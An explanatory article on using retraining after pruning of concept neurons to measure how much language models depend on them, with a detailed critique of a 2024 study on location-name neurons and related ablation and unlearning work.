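# Retraining after pruning as a test of how much a model depends on concept neurons

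## What the test is and what it is meant to measure

In retraining after pruning, researchers remove the parts of a trained neural network that respond to some concept, such as the names of places, then train the network further and record how quickly and fully its performance recovers. Some do this to learn how networks store knowledge. Others want to know whether dangerous or private knowledge will stay deleted from a model. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Barez and Cohen, 2024) reports this experiment on language models that find names in text. Most of the lost performance returned within a few passes over the training data. It is unclear whether such a recovery means that the models never depended on the removed parts.

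### Neurons, concepts and scores

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes on a new list. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" for a single dimension of the output of any component. By this definition, one layer of the base version of BERT, a widely used language model, has 768 neurons, and one of its attention heads (smaller components that draw in information from other words in the sentence) has 64. Other studies remove image filters or single weights, and a result about one kind of unit may not hold for another.

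Training shows the network examples and adjusts its weights slightly each time to reduce its errors. An epoch is one full pass over the training data.

A concept, in this literature, is loosely a group of words with a property in common: names of cities, say, or words ending in "ed". A concept neuron is a neuron that responds more strongly to inputs carrying the concept than to other inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) describes the search for such neurons in its simplest form. One takes a set of words that express the concept (Rome, Paris, London), treats every other word in the corpus as the comparison set, gives each neuron a score, and sorts. The scoring rule that Lo and colleagues used comes from Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. For a concept that is either present or absent it reduces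 to this:

neuron's score = | mean activation on concept words − mean activation on other words |

A neuron whose activation averages 1.4 on place names and 0.2 on everything else scores 1.2. So does one that averages −1.0 on place names and 0.2 on everything else, because the rule ignores the sign of the difference. The top-ranked neurons can therefore include some with lower activations on place names than on other text, which people would not ordinarily call "place-name neurons".

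A neuron's high rank shows only that its activity correlates with a concept. Antverg and Belinkov altered highly ranked neurons, observed the model's predictions, and found that the information a neuron encodes only partly overlaps with the information the model uses. For example, a neuron can respond reliably to place names even if nothing later in the network uses its output. Finding out whether the network uses a neuron requires altering it.

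The tasks in these experiments often consist of marking items in a text, and three scores measure how well a network does this. Precision is the share of marked items that are correct. Recall is the share of the items present in the text that the network finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. If a text contains 16 place names and a network marks 10 words as place names, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 0.80 (8/10), its recall is 0.50 (8/16) and its F1 is about 0.62.

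### The procedure

1. Train the network on a task that requires the concept, and record its score.
2. Rank the neurons by their response to the concept.
3. Remove the neurons at the top of the ranking, usually by setting their activations or their weights to zero.
4. Measure the score again, having changed nothing else.
5. Retrain the damaged network on the task.
6. Measure at regular intervals. Lo and colleagues report scores every two epochs.
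7. Rank the neurons afresh, to see where in the retrained network the concept now appears.

An experimenter who stops at step 4 has done an ablation, which means switching neurons off and measuring the effect. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) reports a typical ablation on translation and language models. The experimenters set neurons to zero and used the drop in performance to measure how much the network depended on them.

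Steps 3 and 5 together come from engineering, where pruning means removing weights or whole neurons to make a network smaller. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, write the operation as a change from f(x; W) to f(x; M ⊙ W′). Here x is the input, W the original weights and M a mask of zeros and ones. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the mask and the weights entry by entry, which removes every weight whose mask entry is zero. W′ may differ from W because retraining changes the remaining weights. Engineers generally try to remove the parts that matter least to the network's performance, often the weights closest to zero. The concept experiment instead removes the neurons that look most important.

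The test does not always follow the engineers' rule of keeping the pruning mask fixed during retraining. *STARFISH* (2026), a method for repairing pruned image classifiers, defines recovery as regaining the full network's accuracy without changing the mask, so whatever was pruned stays removed. If an experiment instead sets weights to zero once and then trains as usual, those weights can become nonzero again.

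The retraining recipe also affects recovery. In *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020) pruned image and translation networks by the size of their weights, without regard to concepts, and then retrained them. The usual recipe, fine-tuning, continues from the final weights with a small fixed learning rate (the size of each shift in the weights). Their own recipe, learning rate rewinding, starts from the same weights but returns to the larger learning rates used earlier in training. It recovered more accuracy than fine-tuning across a range of retraining times. Recovery speed therefore depends on the recipe as well as the network, so epoch counts from studies that used different recipes are not directly comparable.

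### Reading a recovery curve

Plotting the score against the number of epochs since pruning gives a recovery curve. Its starting point shows how far the score first dropped, and its slope shows how much each further epoch restores. The curve also shows how many epochs the network takes to reach a chosen threshold and how far the score remains from the original at the end.

The choice of recovery threshold matters. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, has long used a measure called "relearn time". The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines this as the number of epochs a model needs to regain its original accuracy on the forgotten data. But a model may regain most of its accuracy quickly and then stay just below the original level for a very long time, so counting epochs to full recovery would make it look slow. Some researchers therefore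 accept any score within a set margin of the original.

After retraining, a pruned network can perform worse or better than the original. In *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025), a study of a simple generative network that did not involve concept neurons, heavy pruning did damage that retraining could not fully reverse. Blalock and colleagues found many reports of pruned networks that ended up more accurate than the originals.

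Networks start from different scores and fall by different amounts, so it helps to express recovery as a share of what the network lost:

normalised recovery at epoch t = (score at epoch t − score after pruning) / (original score − score after pruning)

Suppose a network scores 0.90 before pruning, 0.30 just after it, and 0.75 after two epochs of retraining. Pruning lowered the score by 0.60 and retraining restored 0.45, so the normalised recovery is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. A value above 1 means that the network scores higher than it did before pruning. The measure is unreliable when the initial drop is small. If pruning lowers the score only from 0.90 to 0.88, a change of 0.01 in the retrained score changes the normalised recovery by 0.5. The measure also doesn't show the size of the initial drop, which should be reported alongside it.

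Other studies define "recovery" differently. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines it as the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model in the invented example scored 0.90 after the extra training, this ratio would be 0.83 rather than 0.75, and a network that had regained nothing would still get 0.33. The ratio has one advantage over the normalised formula, which is that it accounts for the effect of the extra training on an undamaged model.

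### Three meanings of "depends on"

The claim that a network depends on certain neurons can mean at least three things.

Dependence can mean current reliance, which is how far performance falls when one removes the neurons and changes nothing else. The performance drop before retraining measures this imperfectly. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later layer partly compensates as soon as an experimenter switches off an earlier one, without retraining. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that such self-repair can make an ablated component look less important than it was.

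Dependence can also mean that the neurons would be hard to replace. Replaceability is how quickly and fully the rest of the network can take over their role with retraining. For a given retraining recipe and training set, the later part of the recovery curve most directly measures replaceability.

The claim can also be about where the knowledge is. Residual knowledge is the information about the concept that remains in the surviving weights after pruning. No point on the curve measures it, but complete removal can be defined exactly for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Deeb and Roger use the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Had the true answer been 1949, the model would have learned 1949. Removal has fully succeeded if the remaining weights would not be predictably different in that case. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained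 weights and U for the removal procedure, the condition is I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, which is zero exactly when the two quantities are statistically independent. Place names do not fit this definition well, because a network trained on English can often infer from spelling and grammar which words name places.

These meanings can lead to very different conclusions about the same network. In an invented example, a network marks place names with an F1 of 0.90. Removing twenty particular neurons lowers its F1 to 0.05, and one epoch of retraining raises it to 0.88, a normalised recovery of 0.98. The drop shows that the network depended almost completely on the twenty neurons before retraining, while the recovery shows that it could do without them after one epoch. Both conclusions are correct, and they concern different quantities.

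We cannot tell from the numbers how much residual knowledge the network had. Another group of neurons may already have been separating place names from other words, but with almost no weight in the output layer until one epoch of retraining increased it. Or the surviving network may have had only general knowledge of English and learned the category from thousands of labelled examples during that epoch. Both explanations would produce the same curve. The same problem affects any measure that infers what a model still knows from how fast it relearns. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), for example, takes slow relearning as a sign that the forgotten data no longer influences the model.

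### Rival explanations of a fast recovery

Deeb and Roger make a related criticism of relearning time. They argue that without a reliable baseline, nobody can tell from the number of training steps whether information was hidden or gone. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one may be true of the same run.

Other neurons may already have held the concept. Pruning removes only the neurons ranked above some cutoff, and those below it can carry a weaker or partial version of the same information. Lo and colleagues suggest something close to this when they describe some neurons as "primed". They found that the neurons that took up the pruned concept tended to have responded to similar concepts beforehand, but they caution that the exact relationship is unclear.

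The removed neurons may recover during retraining, because setting a weight to zero does not stop ordinary training from changing it at the next update. Engineers sometimes allow this on purpose, and Blalock and colleagues trace the practice of "reviving" pruned weights to work from 1997. If it happens in a concept experiment, the recovery curve reflects the repair of the old neurons and is not evidence that the rest of the network could replace them.

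The retraining data may also have taught the concept anew. Retraining commonly uses the same labelled examples as the original training, so a network with no trace of the concept left could still learn it. Leaving the tested items out of the data does not entirely remove the problem. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Phi-1.5, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors. The question set was newer than the model, so the model's earlier training could not have covered these authors. Its accuracy still rose on held-out questions about other invented people, which Feng and colleagues attribute to spurious correlations in the question set.

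Finally, extra training might have raised the score of any version of the model, pruned or not. The pruned network is trained for several more epochs than the original, and if the original stopped training early, those epochs alone can raise the score. DistilGPT2, one of the models in the place-name experiment, finished above its score before pruning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of unlearning in networks that store facts as links between entities, avoids this kind of error by measuring recovery against a reference model that received the same fine-tuning.

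## What removal shows before any retraining

The score just after pruning, the first point on a recovery curve, is the most direct evidence of how much the model currently relies on the pruned neurons. A low score is not enough by itself, since removing almost any large set of neurons does some harm. If the model relies on these neurons for the concept, pruning them should hurt performance on the concept more than performance on other material, and more than pruning the same number of random neurons would.

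### Selective losses and their limits

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) report one of the clearest selective losses in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* They looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 language models. Their neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. They set the top-ranked fraction to zero and measured surprisal, which is −ln(p) nats for a word or word piece to which the model gave probability p.

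In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the Chinese-selective neurons raised the average surprisal of one Chinese sentence by 10.7 nats and that of one English sentence by 0.5. The scale is logarithmic, so the typical word piece became about 44,000 times less probable in the Chinese sentence and about 1.6 times less probable in the English one. On a test set of 12 sentences per language, switching off the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but switching off the English-selective neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

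Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons tied to relations such as "the CEO of" or "the mother of" in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. They counted each output of a feed-forward layer's three weight matrices as a neuron. For each of 12 relations, they set the 3,000 highest-ranked neurons to zero, about 0.4% of the feed-forward neurons in the smaller model and 0.2% in the larger. They then tested each model on about 50 facts per relation, involving people, companies or places that had not appeared in the facts used to find the neurons.

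Accuracy fell notably for most relations, while removing 3,000 random neurons made little difference on average over ten draws. Even on the facts used to find the neurons, the drop was only moderate for some relations, such as which company makes a product. Accuracy reached zero only for the countries of landmarks in the 13B model. Removing more than 3,000 neurons lowered accuracy further, and Liu and colleagues infer from this that different facts of the same kind depend on different neurons. A small drop may therefore mean only that the experimenter removed too few of the ranked neurons.

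Switching off one relation's neurons also lowered accuracy on other relations. The "father" and "mother" relations shared 2,053 of 3,000 neurons in the 7B model, and switching off the "father" neurons lowered accuracy on "mother". Switching off the neurons for which constellation a star is in lowered accuracy on which continent a landmark is in, though the connection between these relations is much less obvious. Accuracy on some relations rose when another relation's neurons were switched off, so those neurons had apparently been interfering.

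Results from an image generator are more mixed. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates pictures from written descriptions. They use "concept neuron" to mean a single weight in the layers that connect the text to the picture. They selected weights where small changes strongly affected how well the picture matched the description, as scored by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Switching off the 23 "Van Gogh" weights removed the painter's style from the sample pictures but also damaged unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man. The generator still drew dogs after all 14 "Dog" weights were switched off.

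Mansi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge needed to draw dogs is spread across the whole network. This is plausible, but the selection may also have missed weights that mattered. The number of qualifying weights depends on a threshold, and in another of their tests it fell from 34 to 7 as they raised the threshold from one to three standard deviations above the mean. They illustrate the Van Gogh and dog results with sample pictures and give no success rates, so neither result is strong evidence.

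### Damage that leaves the concept in place

An immediate drop can overstate how much a network relied on the removed neurons for the concept. The neurons may have served several purposes, as the spoiled portrait suggests. Setting them to zero can also disrupt later layers that have adapted to their usual values. If a neuron's activation usually stays near 3, a zero is unlike the inputs those layers received in training. Some experimenters therefore substitute the neuron's average activation, a check that Wu and colleagues recommend for their own language results.

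A network may also do worse on a task while its representation of the relevant concept stays intact. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, found a case of this with attention heads instead of neurons. They showed language models seven words arranged in a pattern and asked for the eighth. After "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", for example, the right answer is "risk". In Llama-3.1-70B they identified 130 "repetition heads", which attend mostly to the repeated words. These heads were in layers close to the heads that represent the abstract pattern, and heads that scored high on attending to repeated words also tended to score high on representing the pattern. The repetition heads therefore looked like a possible source of the pattern information.

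Pinier and colleagues set the repetition heads' outputs to zero and examined 73 pattern-representing heads in later layers. They mainly measured how similarly each of these later heads grouped the test items in multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Task accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but this similarity rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427. Someone who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that the repetition heads supplied the concept. A classifier that read the later heads' outputs still identified the pattern every time, but it also did so in all the control conditions, so the test may have been too easy to reveal partial damage.

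A loss of 5.5 percentage points may be too mild to disturb the representation, whichever heads are removed. The usual random control can't rule this out, because it matches only the number of components removed, and removing equal numbers can do very unequal harm. Pinier and colleagues therefore used damage-matched random sets. They drew random heads from the same layers, in the same proportions, excluding any head with a strong preference for repeated or distinctive words. They then adjusted the size of the set until removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by about as much as removing the repetition heads did. They drew five such sets, each of only 25 heads. As a further control, they removed 130 "novelty heads", which attend to the odd word out, from roughly the same layers.

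| Heads removed | Number | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Change in concept measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition heads | 130 | 5.5 | +0.026 |
| Damage-matched random heads (mean of five sets) | 25 | 3.8 | −0.017 |
| Novelty heads from similar layers | 130 | 15 | −0.060 |

The random sets were an imperfect match for the repetition heads, since removing them reduced log-probability more (0.090 nats against 0.059) but accuracy less. The five sets also varied widely, with accuracy losses from 0 to 8.5 points, and the spread in the concept measure (a standard deviation of 0.016) was about as large as its average fall. The control still supports the modest conclusion that removing the repetition heads disturbed the representation no more than comparable damage elsewhere did.

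The same experiments suggest that a random control should match the targeted components in layer as well as number. When Pinier and colleagues removed the 800 heads that most resembled novelty heads, from anywhere in the network, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 heads at random usually lowered it to below 50%. Yet removing 130 novelty heads from the part of the network where the repetition heads are lowered accuracy by 15 points. A component's location can evidently matter as much as what it responds to, and a control matched only in number cannot separate these two effects.

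### Compensation without training

The immediate drop in performance can also understate the model's current reliance on the removed neurons, because later layers can compensate at once. Removing an earlier part changes their input, and therefore their output, without changing any of their weights.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues switched off an attention layer while a language model was recalling facts and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the correct answer. They found that later layers helped compensate for the missing one. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and might be expected to teach a network to cope with damage.

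Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the correct answer's score, and a later layer adds an extra 1.4 when the first is removed. Removing the first layer then lowers the score by only 0.6 rather than 2.0.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and tested them on ordinary text. The rest of the model usually made up for part of the lost contribution, but the amount varied widely between texts and sometimes exceeded what was lost. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms for this repair. Language models rescale their activations just before the output, so when a head's contribution is removed, the remaining contributions can be scaled up. Some neurons also normally cancel part of what a head adds, and they cancel less when the head is removed.

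Compensation can be especially strong in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times on each input. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, which passes its input through the same 48 layers four times. They removed directions instead of neurons. A direction is a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons, written as a vector d of length 1. Removing it changes the activations h as follows:

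h → h − (h · d) d

This subtracts the part of h along d and leaves the rest unchanged. One of Wang and Reid's prompts is a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The prompt does not contain the word "Italy", but they could read it in the model's activations from the second pass onwards.

The researchers took 42 questions that the model answered correctly and removed the direction for the concept each question depended on. All 42 answers stayed correct when they removed it during the second pass only, but 71% did when they removed it during the second, third and fourth passes. The one-pass result alone would have suggested that the model did not use the concept.

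A related experiment shows that later passes can undo such a change by working out the original concept again from the prompt. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another during the second pass. In the trials where this failed to change the final answer, the answer implied by the new concept had reached a median rank of 7 among the possible next tokens by the end of that pass. By the end of the fourth pass, its median rank had fallen to 44 and the original answer ranked first again.

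The damage was harder to repair when more directions were removed. Removing ten directions during the second pass left only 6 of the 42 answers correct, whereas removing ten directions for random words left 87% to 97% of answers intact across the three models. Wang and Reid conclude that the next pass can rebuild a single deleted direction but not everything the removed group carried. However, their control matched only the number of directions, not the amount of activity removed. They chose the ten directions that best reconstructed the model's activations, so general damage probably explains some of the drop in correct answers.

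A small immediate drop therefore has at least two possible causes. The network may not have been using the removed part, or it may already have contained a substitute. Removing the suspected substitute as well can help distinguish them, much as removing the direction from every remaining pass did in Ouro.

### Active neurons and needed neurons

A small drop may also mean that the experimenter removed the wrong neurons. The doubt that a responsive neuron is a needed one goes back to Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They studied image classifiers and gave each unit a selectivity score:

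selectivity = (mean activation for its favourite class − mean activation for other classes) / (sum of the two means)

A unit's selectivity is 1 if it responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all classes. Morcos and colleagues switched units off and found that selectivity was a poor predictor of how much the network's accuracy fell. However, accuracy over all classes can hide the effect of removing a specialised unit. In a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object, a unit could be essential for recognising one of them and still have almost no effect on overall accuracy. Their finding therefore does not rule out that a model needs neurons selective for place names in order to handle place names.

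In later work on narrower tasks, Wu and colleagues ranked language neurons in two ways. For their main results they multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that activation, which estimates how much the error would change if the neuron were off. In nine of the models they also ranked neurons by the difference in activation between Chinese and English. With the ranking by estimated effect, removing the Chinese neurons caused a selective loss in every model, and removing the English ones rarely did. With the ranking by activation, removing each language's neurons caused a selective loss in seven of the nine. Only the weaker claim that most models contain some language-specific neurons held under both rankings.

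Pinier and colleagues made a similar comparison for attention heads in 17 models. One of their rankings scored how well a head's output represented the abstract pattern. Another estimated how much the correct answer's probability would rise if the head's normal output were restored in a run where the pattern had been scrambled. They removed heads from the top of each ranking and subtracted the loss caused by removing the same number of random heads. The extra loss peaked at 20.7 percentage points for heads ranked by representation and at 42.6 for heads ranked by effect, with fewer heads removed at the second peak. Heads that represent the concept mattered more than random ones in all 17 models, but representation was a much weaker guide than effect to which heads the model needed.

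Even a neuron's response to a concept can look stronger than it is. When Wu and colleagues selected the single neurons most selective for concepts such as Paris or Einstein, the neurons' selectivity fell by roughly half or more on examples not used to choose them. Forcing such a neuron to be active also made the model's text worse and did not make the text mention the concept.

In their place-name experiment, Lo and colleagues ranked neurons by differences in activation, so they may have pruned active neurons that the task did not need and kept less active ones that it did. If the needed neurons survive pruning, a fast recovery does little to show whether the network could have replaced them.

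## Pruning location-name neurons and retraining language models

In three language models, Lo and colleagues pruned the neurons that responded most differently to location names, retrained the models, and looked for where the concept had reappeared. The models' task was named entity recognition, marking the names in a text and classifying each one. The text came from CoNLL-2003, a collection of Reuters news stories with labels for persons, locations, organisations and miscellaneous names. Its English training set contains 14,987 sentences and 7,140 labelled locations.

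### Models, neurons and ranking

DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT with 66 million weights, and it processes a whole sentence at once. DistilGPT2, with 82 million weights, and GPT-2 process text from left to right, so they label each word without using the words after it. This puts them at a disadvantage in finding names. Lo and colleagues give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion weights, but their results for it cover an embedding layer and 12 further layers. That fits the smallest GPT-2, which has about 124 million weights, rather than the 1.5-billion-weight version, which has 48 layers. The experiment therefore probably included no model larger than about 124 million weights.

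A neuron in this study is one position in a layer's output. NeuroX, the toolkit that Lo and colleagues used, arranges activations in a table with a row for each token (a word or word piece) and a column for each neuron. DistilBERT and DistilGPT2 each have an embedding layer, numbered 0, and six further layers. Each layer has 768 neurons, so each model has 5,376.

To rank the neurons for a concept z, Lo and colleagues computed:

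r(z) = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over every other label z′

Here q(z) lists each neuron's mean activation on words with the label z, and the subtraction is done neuron by neuron. The experiment used only two labels, location and everything else, so the sum has a single term and reduces to Antverg and Belinkov's score for a concept that is either present or absent. The labelled words came from BERT ConceptNet, a dataset of 1.7 million tokens with 219 labels for concepts that researchers had found inside BERT. When a trained linear classifier was used to rank the neurons instead, the numerical results changed by less than 1%.

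The formula does not adjust for the scale of a neuron's activations. A neuron that averages 12 on location names and 10 on other words scores 2, while one that averages 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.2, even if the second separates the two groups of words more cleanly. Neurons in layers with small activations therefore tend to rank low.

Lo and colleagues set the weights of the top-ranked half of all neurons to zero, or about 2,688 neurons in each of the two smaller models. A cut that large must include many neurons that are only slightly selective for locations. By comparison, Liu and colleagues removed less than 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons in their study of relation neurons in Llama 2.

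They then retrained the models with the original fine-tuning recipe, but for eight epochs instead of three.

These details come from the January 2024 preprint. The abstract of the version that Lo and colleagues published that August is a little more cautious about the claim that single neurons can blend old and new concepts, using "suggests" where the preprint used "demonstrates". The index NLPExplorer lists links from the published paper to a scoring library and to NeuroX, but none to a repository for the experiment's own code.

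### The recovery curves

The table gives mean F1 over three runs for all four kinds of name together, with normalised recovery in brackets.

| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| Just after pruning | 0.034 (0) | 0.385 (0) | 0.219 (0) |
| 2 epochs | 0.915 (0.98) | 0.454 (1.41) | 0.330 (0.50) |
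| 4 epochs | 0.924 (0.99) | 0.472 (1.78) | 0.402 (0.82) |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 (0.99) | 0.495 (2.24) | 0.436 (0.97) |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 (0.99) | 0.507 (2.49) | 0.453 (1.04) |

In the one run that Lo and colleagues report for location names alone, pruning cut DistilBERT's F1 on those names from 0.959 to 0.049. Retraining had recovered 98% of the loss by the first measurement, after two epochs, when F1 reached 0.941. It reached 0.955 after eight. Pruning the neurons for person names had a similar effect, with F1 on person names falling from 0.965 to 0.020, then rising to 0.947 after two epochs and 0.949 after eight. For GPT-2, they report where the concept reappeared but no recovery scores.

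Lo and colleagues call this recovery rapid, but the first measurement comes after two epochs, which is a lot of training here. With eight sentences per batch, two epochs take about 3,750 weight updates, two-thirds of the roughly 5,600 in the original fine-tuning. By then the pruned network had seen 7,140 labelled locations twice. A network that recovered within 50 updates would probably have kept most of what it needed, whereas one that took all 3,750 might have learned the task again. The curve has no earlier points, so it doesn't show whether the network recovered early or needed all that training.

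The DistilGPT2 curve is harder to interpret. Pruning lowered F1 by only 0.049, and the retrained model finished 0.073 above its original score, which gives an oddly high normalised recovery of 2.49. Lo and colleagues suggest that the reorganisation after pruning could improve performance. A simpler explanation is that three epochs were too few to train DistilGPT2 fully. Its score was still rising between the sixth and eighth epochs, and the randomly pruned version also finished above its starting score. Training an unpruned DistilGPT2 for the same eight extra epochs would have tested this explanation, but Lo and colleagues don't report doing so.

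The preprint's results for a single DistilGPT2 run can't settle the matter because the table contains an error. It gives the base model a precision of 0.392 and an F1 of 0.936, but with that precision, even perfect recall would give an F1 of only 0.56. The recall and F1 columns repeat the numbers from a DistilBERT run. The precision column seems to list, from top to bottom, the precision, recall and F1 of the base model (0.392, 0.486, 0.434) and then of the pruned model (0.368, 0.423, 0.394). Those values are close to the three-run averages, but they leave no results for the retrained model.

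### A general breakdown

Lo and colleagues take DistilBERT's collapse as confirmation that they had removed the neurons it used most for finding names. They also describe the loss as more pronounced on location names than overall, which is true only of recall. Recall fell 93% on locations and 84% overall, while precision fell 95.9% and 98%, and F1 fell 94.9% and 96%. The network became about as bad at finding people and organisations as at finding places.

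Pruning the person-name neurons did about as much overall damage to DistilBERT as pruning the location neurons. Overall F1 was 0.037 after pruning the person neurons, compared with 0.028 in one run and 0.037 in another after pruning the location neurons. With the person neurons pruned, F1 on person names was slightly lower than overall F1, at 0.020, which hints at selectivity. But Lo and colleagues do not give the score on locations after pruning person neurons, or on person names after pruning location neurons. Those comparisons would show whether each set of neurons mattered more for its own concept.

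The errors also suggest a general breakdown. Just after pruning, DistilBERT's overall precision was 0.019 and its recall 0.147. The English test part of CoNLL-2003 has 5,648 names in 46,435 tokens, so these scores would mean that the network marked nearly 44,000 names, of which about 830 were correct. It must have been marking a name at roughly nine words in ten. The validation part gives nearly the same proportion. If pruning had removed only what the network had learned about locations, one would expect it to miss them or label them as other kinds of names. The output layer was probably receiving activations very unlike those it was trained on, and correcting that may require little relearning about locations.

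Pruning the location-name neurons was likely to impair some other concepts in any case, because one neuron can encode several concepts and setting it to zero removes its activations for all of them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) criticises methods that assign whole neurons to concepts. It proposes assigning concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation instead, because different concepts tend to produce distinct, roughly bell-shaped distributions of activation within the same neuron.

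The random-pruning control supports the same conclusion. Removing the same number of neurons at random from DistilGPT2 lowered F1 by 0.224, more than four times the drop from removing the location neurons. This suggests that DistilGPT2 relied less on the half of its neurons ranked highest for locations than on a typical random half. Lo and colleagues say they expected the larger drop because random neurons probably do not capture coherent concepts that matter for finding names, but removing neurons that matter less should do less damage.

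One possible reason is that the two kinds of pruning removed neurons from different layers. Lo and colleagues' layer results imply that location pruning removed at most about 26 of the 768 neurons in DistilGPT2's embedding layer. Random pruning would have removed about 384, and every later layer builds on that layer's output. In DistilBERT, the ranking put roughly 330 embedding neurons in the top half. This difference may be why location pruning ruined DistilBERT and barely affected DistilGPT2. A random control that removed as many neurons from each layer as location pruning did would have tested this explanation. DistilBERT had no random control.

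Lo and colleagues also conclude from the control that rapid recovery is specific to pruning concept neurons. The randomly pruned model did regain a smaller share of its lost F1 in the first two epochs, but it gained more in absolute terms (0.111 against 0.069) because it had lost more. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that concept neurons are unusually easy to replace.

### Where the concept reappeared

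To trace the concept, Lo and colleagues gave every neuron a saliency score between 0 and 1. They sorted the neurons with the ranking formula and divided the list into groups of 100. Neurons in the top group scored 1, and scores fell with each group after that. They counted a neuron as salient if it scored above 0.5.

To check the saliency measure, the researchers listed the words that most affected selected neurons. The results were mixed. A neuron with a saliency of 0.810 responded to "Lithuanian", "Australian" and "Malaysian", among other words. One with the maximum score responded most to "Outback", "Burger", "Fords", "Alignment" and "Universe", of which only "Outback" has an obvious connection to location names.

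In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the salient neurons fell from 22.1% before pruning to 9.0% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. Lo and colleagues conclude from such changes that the concept moved from later layers towards the middle of the network. They describe these figures as percentages of each layer's neurons, but each column adds up to 100%, so the figures must be shares of a total.

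Saliency is a poor basis for this conclusion because it is a rank. About half of a model's neurons score above 0.5 regardless of what the model has learned. If the top 50 of 100 neurons stop activating, the neuron that ranked 60th becomes 10th even though its own activity hasn't changed.

Pruning also directly changes each layer's share of the salient neurons. The last layer of DistilBERT had the most salient neurons and therefore lost the most, roughly 594 of its 768. The remaining 174 were about 6.5% of all surviving neurons. If the pruned neurons dropped to the bottom of the ranking, the last layer's share would have fallen from 22.1% to about 6.5% before retraining began. Its share after retraining was higher, at 9.0%, so retraining may have moved the concept back towards the last layer. Layer 4 had about 15% of the surviving neurons but ended with 20.1% of the salient ones, so it gained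 more than pruning alone would explain.

The averages for person names show a similar effect. After pruning and retraining, mean saliency in DistilBERT rose from 0.559 to 0.797 in layer 5 and from 0.610 to 0.872 in layer 6. Mean saliency across the whole network is about 0.5 by construction. If the pruned neurons rank last and are excluded from the averages, pruning alone raises the mean for the remaining neurons to about 0.75, a rise of 0.25. Retraining may therefore not have contributed to the reported rises of 0.24 and 0.26.

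Measuring the surviving neurons both immediately after pruning and after retraining would separate the two effects. Lo and colleagues' tables of salient neurons cover only the original and retrained models. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026), which did not involve concept neurons, includes a measurement immediately after pruning. It divides the surviving units' average activity at that point by their average activity at the end of the following training period. After the last round of pruning, this ratio was about 84% in one setting and 90% in another, so the surviving units became more active during that training.

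The DistilGPT2 results have another problem. The next table gives the percentage of the salient neurons that are in each layer, for both the concept-pruning experiment and the random control.

| Layer | Concept pruning: original model | Concept pruning: retrained model | Random pruning: original model | Random pruning: retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 5.9 |
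| 2 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 19.1 | 19.3 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 14.5 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 15.3 |
| 6 | 25.8 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 28.3 |

Both "original model" columns describe an unpruned DistilGPT2 fine-tuned for the same task, so they should roughly agree, but the last layer has 25.8% of the salient neurons in one and 7.0% in the other. The "original model" column in the random control closely matches the retrained model's column in the concept experiment.

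The two columns may be in the wrong order for one of the experiments. If they are swapped in the concept experiment, the concept moved into the last layer instead of out of it. If they are swapped in the random control, random pruning produced the same shift towards the middle as concept pruning, and the contrast Lo and colleagues draw disappears. The difference could also be real variation between runs, but then the pattern is too unstable to support a claim about relocation.

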